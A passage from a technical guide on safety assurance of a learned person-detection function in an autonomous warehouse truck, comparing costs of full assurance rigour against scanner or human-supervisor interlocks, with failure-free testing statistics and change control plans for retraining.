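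One way to do this is to follow a single hazard through the records. For the truck, a reviewer could choose the crouching picker in poor light. The hazard record should lead to a requirement with a detection rate and a distance, then to identifiable training pictures, a separate set of test pictures, a result for that test set alone, and a decision about any failures. If the only result is an average score for all people in all conditions, the developers have not shown that they controlled this hazard.

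The dates in the records should also show that the developers set the required detection rate before they saw the results and put the test pictures aside before training began. If the requirement changed from 99% to 97% the day after the network scored 97.4%, the reviewer needs a safety reason for the change. The reviewer should also rerun the tests on the exact version of the network that the truck will use, because a report on last month's version is weak evidence about a network that the developers have since retrained.

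A useful review normally finds mistakes. JS-SSA's guide requires reviewers to record any errors they find in safety-critical code and send them to the developers for correction, and the same practice works for data. If a team checked 12,000 labels and reported no errors, the reviewer can test the process by secretly mislabelling 50 pictures and having the team repeat the check. Suppose the team finds 40 of the 50 planted errors, along with 200 genuine ones. It caught 80% of the planted errors, so there were probably about 250 genuine errors, of which about 50 remain undetected. This estimate is too low if the planted errors were easier to see than the genuine ones, but it is still better evidence than a signed statement that the labels were checked.

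The reviewer should be especially careful with tasks that are not meaningful for a neural network. A report of 100% MC/DC is acceptable evidence for the braking program. If the developers offer it as the code analysis for the trained weights, the reviewer should look for an approved substitute and its results. If either is missing, the task is unfinished, and at index 1 the programme must record a High risk and take it to the acquisition executive.

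## Estimating the cost and choosing between more rigour and an interlock

If a programme has not finished the tasks for index 1, its manager has to decide whether the money would be better spent on finishing them or on an interlock. Published cost figures are of limited help because they differ on how steeply cost rises with category, and none covers a learned function.

### Measured costs of conventional software

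Few developers publish the hours they spend on safety-critical software. Published figures exist for a fly-by-wire flight-control program that a Brazilian manufacturer and a US supplier developed to level A between 2013 and 2017. It took 270,560 hours to produce about 170,000 lines of code, or 1.6 hours per line.

The engineers had estimated 1,257 person-months using the cost model COCOMO II, but the work took 1,780. According to *Software Cost Estimation with COCOMO II* (2001), the model's developers fitted it to expert judgement and data from 161 projects. More than half of the overrun came from underestimating the program's size, since the same formula gives about 1,560 person-months for the actual 170,000 lines.

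Military data are more plentiful but no clearer. SERC's *AFCAA Software Cost Estimation Metrics Manual* (2012) used the cost and size reports that contractors submit to the US Department of Defense. Productivity varied so much between projects that estimates based on the reports were "highly variable".

The cost of a small program matters most for an interlock, and seL4, the core of an operating system, is a useful extreme case. Researchers proved mathematically that it behaves as specified. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, puts the total effort at about 25 person-years, including new research and tools, and thinks a repeat would take fewer than 10. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, so the original work took roughly 5 hours per line. Klein (2017), writing for the same project, estimates that this kind of proof costs about five times as much as good ordinary engineering of embedded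 software, but less than full high-assurance certification.

At 5 hours per line, a 500-line stopping program for the truck's scanner would take 2,500 hours. The rate may be too low for such a small program, because some of the work, such as planning and documentation, does not shrink with the code. Even at double the rate, the most demanding treatment of a short program would take far fewer hours than moderate treatment of a long one.

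### Consultants' rules of thumb

None of these projects shows how cost rises with category, because nobody built the same function at more than one level. Most figures for the rise come from consultants and suppliers. Koopman's *Cost of highly safety critical software* (2018) repeats daily output figures from a study of certification costs for aircraft radios, which labelled them "industry experience". AFuzion, a consultancy, gives the percentage increase in cost from each level to the next and attributes these figures to its work on more than 20 drone projects. The table converts the output figures to hours per line by assuming an eight-hour day, and compounds AFuzion's increases from a starting cost of 1 at level E.

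| Aircraft level | Lines of code per day (Koopman) | Hours per line | Relative cost (AFuzion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 25 to 64 | 0.13 to 0.32 | 1.15 |
| C | 15 to 40 | 0.20 to 0.53 | 1.55 |
| B | 8 to 20 | 0.40 to 1.0 | 1.71 |
| A | 3 to 12 | 0.67 to 2.7 | 1.79 |

Level A costs five to eight times as much per line as level D according to the output figures, but 1.56 times as much according to AFuzion's. The flight-control project falls within the output range for level A, but a single project at one level is not enough to determine which ratio is right.

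Part of the disagreement may come from differences in what developers already do. A company that routinely writes requirements and reviews its code has less to add. Electronic Design's *DO-178B* quotes a consultant, Vance Hilderman, who found that new suppliers expected the aviation software standard to add 50% to 100% to development costs, while experienced suppliers estimated 20%.

AFuzion's largest step in cost, from level D to level C, matches the largest rise in the standard's number of objectives, from about two dozen to 62. The number then rises only to 69 at level B and 71 at level A. However, the count is a poor measure of cost, because an objective that requires independent checking may take far more work than one that requires a plan.

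In *What is the Development Effort?*, the engineering firm Solcept gives similarly rough figures for industrial and automotive software. It suggests 125 to 500 hours per thousand lines for SIL 1 and 2, and 400 to 2,500 for SIL 3 and 4. It also cites an article on ISO 26262 that puts the cost of a car function at 1.5 to 3 times that of an ordinary one for ASIL A, and at 10 times or more for ASIL D. Some of these numbers have uncertain origins. Solcept attributes the radio study to the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, but could not trace the "industry established metrics" in it.

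### What is missing for learned functions

There appear to be no good published data on the cost of assuring a learned function in any category. Rates per line of code don't apply, because the program that runs a network may have a few thousand lines whether or not the network is safe. The work goes into collecting, labelling and checking data, and into testing. Nagy reports that problems with training data cause cost overruns, delays and a significant amount of rework, but gives no figures.

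A manager will therefore have to rely on judgement. This is common even for conventional software. *Cost Prediction for V&V and Certification Processes* (Brancati, Pataricza and colleagues, 2015) describes expert judgement as the method industry uses most widely to estimate cost. A team can improve its judgement by recording hours separately for data, training, testing and review from the first version. After two or three retrainings, these records will be better evidence of the team's costs than any published table.

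Even if the cost were known, the benefit would be uncertain. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, argue that nobody has good evidence of whether standards for safety-critical software work. Industries that follow them have good safety records, but careful developers might have built safe systems without them. Graydon and Holloway also point out that a study could show which of two standards works better without showing how much better, and a manager would need to know how much to decide whether the better one was worth its cost.

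### The burden of failure-free testing

As calculated earlier, if the failure rate is constant, it takes about 3/q hours of testing without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that the truck has fewer than q dangerous failures per hour. This holds only if the test resembles real use, the testers notice every dangerous failure, and nobody changes the network during the test.

| Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 trucks running continuously |
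|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001, with no interlock | 30 million | 34 years |
| 0.00001, with an independent interlock that fails on one demand in 100 | 300,000 | About four months |

The interlock saves 29.7 million hours of testing and needs little testing itself. If it works on about 300 demands without a failure, the developers can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in 100. However, the tests of the machine-learning function and the interlock each leave 5% doubt, so together they support only 90% confidence in the overall limit. To reach 95%, the developers could test each part to 97.5% confidence, which takes about 370,000 hours for the function and 370 demands for the interlock.

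Weaknesses shared by the network and the scanner further increase the testing needed. If the scanner also fails in 5% of the cases where the network makes a dangerous error, as with the pickers leaning above its beam, then under the formula for the remaining risk the network can have only about 0.0000017 failures per hour. The test then needs 1.8 million hours, or two years for a hundred trucks.

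A network that barely meets its limit will probably fail the test. A network whose true failure rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure, and at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. After one failure, the developers could continue the test instead of starting again, but they would need 4.7/q hours in total, or 47 million for the stricter limit. They can continue only if they leave the fault in place, because correcting it produces a different network.

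The truck's present network would soon fail the test. It misses a person about once in 100 hours, a thousand times the relaxed limit, so a hundred trucks would record the first miss after about an hour. An interlock that fails once in 100 demands makes it practical to test a good learned function, but it can't make one this poor safe enough.

### Evidence from before the test

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper also argues that redundancy does not avoid the long test. Developers could test several versions of a program to modest limits and multiply their failure rates only if the versions fail independently. As with the paired networks, showing that independence takes about as long as testing the complete system.

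Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), reached a similar limit by a different argument. If assessors know only that a program has run for T hours without failing, then under a standard mathematical representation of their ignorance, the chance that it survives another t hours is T/(T + t), so it has only an even chance of surviving another T hours. A thousand hours without failure is therefore very little evidence that the program will survive the next million, unless the assessors already had strong reasons to trust it. They examined other possible reasons for trust, including experience with similar products and formal proof, and judged that none could support the most extreme claims.

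Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which RAND published in 2016, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars. The American death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, they would have to travel 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Larger fleets can now cover the distance sooner, and Waymo reported passing 100 million driverless miles in 2025. But a company changes its software many times over such a distance, so the miles do not all test the same system.

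Later methods let assessors count some of what they knew beforehand. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars. Assessors state only the confidence they can defend, and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

For the truck, suppose assessors are 90% confident before testing that the failure rate is at most a tenth of the limit q. In the worst case, the other 10% of their belief sits just above the limit, where a bad network is most likely to survive the test. After T failure-free hours, their doubt has shrunk to:

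0.1 × e^(−qT) / (0.1 × e^(−qT) + 0.9 × e^(−qT/10))

With a limit of 0.0000001 per hour, the doubt reaches 5% after 8.3 million hours, instead of 30 million. The saving depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |

At 50% confidence, the method requires slightly more testing than the ordinary calculation. Strong confidence greatly reduces the testing, but the assessors have to justify it. Their 90% confidence is in a failure rate of one in 100 million hours, which is harder to establish than the limit they are trying to show. A proof and a review could support that confidence for a simple stopping program. For a camera network, the evidence would have to come from data checks and test scores, and nobody has shown how to convert those into a number like 90%.

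### Three designs compared

The small truck gives the fairest comparison between rigour and an interlock. Its worst credible mishap is Critical, so under the military standard an independent scanner, or an informed supervisor with enough time, changes the index from 1 to 2. Here, "full rigour" means the tasks required for index 1, and "moderate rigour" means those required for index 2.

Every figure in this comparison is illustrative. A company runs 12 trucks for 4,000 hours a year each and keeps them for five years, a total of 240,000 truck-hours. It retrains the network ten times. The other assumptions are:

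- Moderate rigour takes 8,000 hours of engineering at the start and 800 after each retraining. Full rigour takes twice as long. Engineers cost $100 an hour.
- Scanners cost $150,000 to buy, fit and maintain, and their own assurance takes 2,500 hours. They stop each truck unnecessarily twice an hour, for 30 seconds each time. Lost truck time costs $50 an hour.
- Each supervisor watches three trucks and costs $30 an hour, so four work at any time. Independent cameras, training and tests of their performance cost $150,000. They stop each truck unnecessarily once every two hours.
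- After each retraining, engineers spend 50 hours checking whether the interlock still covers the people the new network misses.

| Cost over five years ($ million) | Full rigour, no interlock | Moderate rigour, scanner | Moderate rigour, supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assurance of the learned function | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Reassessment after retraining | 1.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Assurance of the interlock | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
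| Checks of the interlock after retraining | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Equipment or staff | 0 | 0.15 | 2.40 |
| Unnecessary stops by the interlock | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Total | 3.20 | 2.25 | 4.25 |

The table excludes long failure-free tests because the standard accepts completed tasks instead. If a buyer required testing to demonstrate the stricter limit, the 30 million hours would cost $300 million even at $10 an hour, which would rule out the full-rigour design.

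The totals also don't measure how safe each truck is. If the network missed a person once in 100 hours in all three designs, it would make 2,400 dangerous errors in five years. Suppose the scanner fails once in 1,000 demands, and another one in 1,000 of the network's errors occurs in conditions that defeat the scanner too. About five errors would then end in a collision. With supervisors who fail 9% of the time, about 216 would. With no interlock, all 2,400 would, so the extra rigour would have to make the network about 500 times more reliable to match the scanner. No published evidence suggests that moving up one index improves reliability by anything close to that much.

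### Assumptions that reverse the ranking

The ranking depends most on the price of full rigour. Moderate rigour costs $1.6 million and the scanner adds $0.65 million, so the scanner is the cheaper choice only if full rigour costs more than about 1.4 times as much as moderate rigour. Published estimates fall on both sides of that ratio. AFuzion estimates that level A costs 5% more than level B, while the midpoints of Koopman's ranges imply that it costs nearly twice as much. These estimates are for aircraft levels, not military indices, but they vary too widely for a manager to settle the question from published figures.

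The scanner design would also be slightly more expensive than full rigour if there were about 12 unnecessary stops an hour instead of two, because the stops would then cost $1.2 million. The company could probably prevent so many stops by rearranging the pallets or slowing the trucks near crowded shelves.

Staffing is the main cost of the supervisor design. If each supervisor watched six trucks instead of three, two supervisors would be enough, and the total would fall to $3.05 million, just below the cost of full rigour. But if pickers come into view 10 metres away, a supervisor has to look at the right screen within about 6 seconds. Checking six screens at 2 seconds each takes 12 seconds, so the supervisor would look in time in only about half of cases. Watching six trucks each would therefore remove most of the protection that justified moderate rigour.

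For a short trial, a supervisor would cost less than scanners. With three trucks, six months and no retraining, one supervisor would cost about $210,000, made up of $60,000 in wages and $150,000 in preparation. The scanners would cost about $280,000, nearly all of it for their assurance. A company might reasonably start with a supervisor, provided the trial is slow enough for him to intervene, and fit scanners before expanding the fleet.

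For the large truck, the hazard is Catastrophic and one scanner leaves the index at 1. At the same prices, full rigour plus the scanner would cost $3.85 million. If a second independent device doubled the interlock costs but justified index 2, the total would be $2.9 million, less than with one scanner. The supervisor would also leave the index at 1, and the design that uses him would cost $5.85 million.

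### Changes that reopen the category

A grade applies to a particular design, used in a particular way. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, written mainly by US defence staff, call for periodic or event-driven revalidation after a system enters service. The events that matter for the truck differ in what they can undo:

| Change | What it can affect | What the engineers should check |
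|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | The people the network misses, and the overlap with the interlock | The learning tasks, and the interlock's coverage of the new misses |
| New site | Lighting, floors, clothing, shelf design and how people move | The data, the stopping distance and the control category |
| Higher speed | Severity, stopping distance and the time available to intervene | The whole grade, starting with the injury analysis |
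| Removed or weakened interlock | The control category | Every task that the credit made unnecessary |

Retraining usually doesn't change the severity or the index, because neither depends on how accurate the network is. It can still weaken the case for the interlock. If a new version begins to miss people leaning out of shelf bays, more of its errors will occur where the scanner cannot detect people either.

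Doubling the small truck's speed to 2 metres per second quadruples its energy, from 75 joules to 300, so the analysis that supported a crushed foot as the worst injury no longer applies. If the worst credible outcome became a death, the index with one scanner would rise from 2 to 1. The stopping distance would also grow from 0.75 to 2 metres, so the old protective field would be too short.

Removing the scanner puts the function back in control category 1, and the company must then do the code analysis it had avoided. The same is true if someone disables the scanner in software or assigns more trucks to a supervisor than the assessment allowed. These changes are easy to overlook because a maintenance team could make one in an afternoon without involving the learned function's developers.

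A company will need to keep retraining the network rather than freeze it. The National Academies committee argues that a system in an open environment will keep encountering new kinds of objects, so its developers need a continuing process for collecting data, retraining and verifying. In a warehouse, a new style of uniform might require retraining. In the comparison, each retraining costs $160,000 under full rigour and $85,000 with the scanner, so frequent retraining strengthens the case for an interlock.

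### Agreeing on changes in advance

Much of the cost of retraining comes from arguing again about what evidence is sufficient. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer settle this when it first applies for authorisation. Congress confirmed the FDA's power to do so in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which has three parts:

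- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making them, covering data, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and the release of updates
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they interact

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If a new version fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new submission. The EU AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider defined at the initial assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not require a new assessment.

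A plan for the small truck could permit retraining on new pictures from the same warehouse, provided the type of network and the top speed stayed the same. The protocol might require fresh test pictures, a minimum detection rate for each listed condition, and a check of the scanner against every person the new network missed. The plan would not cover a new site, a higher speed or any change to the scanner. In a military programme, the buyer would have to approve the plan, and the JS-SSA guide's requirement for full retesting would still apply unless the buyer agreed to tailor it.

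Suppose such a plan cut the reassessment time after each retraining from 800 hours to 300 under moderate rigour, and from 1,600 to 600 under full rigour. The scanner design would then cost $1.75 million and the full-rigour design $2.2 million. The gap would halve because the plan saves more hours under full rigour. A good change plan therefore makes the choice between rigour and an interlock depend less on how often the company retrains.

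Using the same acceptance test repeatedly raises the chance that an unacceptable network will eventually pass. A test at 95% confidence gives a network that is only just unacceptable a 5% chance of passing. If the company submitted ten such networks over five years, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. Lowering the chance to 0.5% per test would reduce that 40% to about 5%. To show a miss rate below 1%, each new version would then have to detect the person in every one of about 530 staged encounters, instead of 300.
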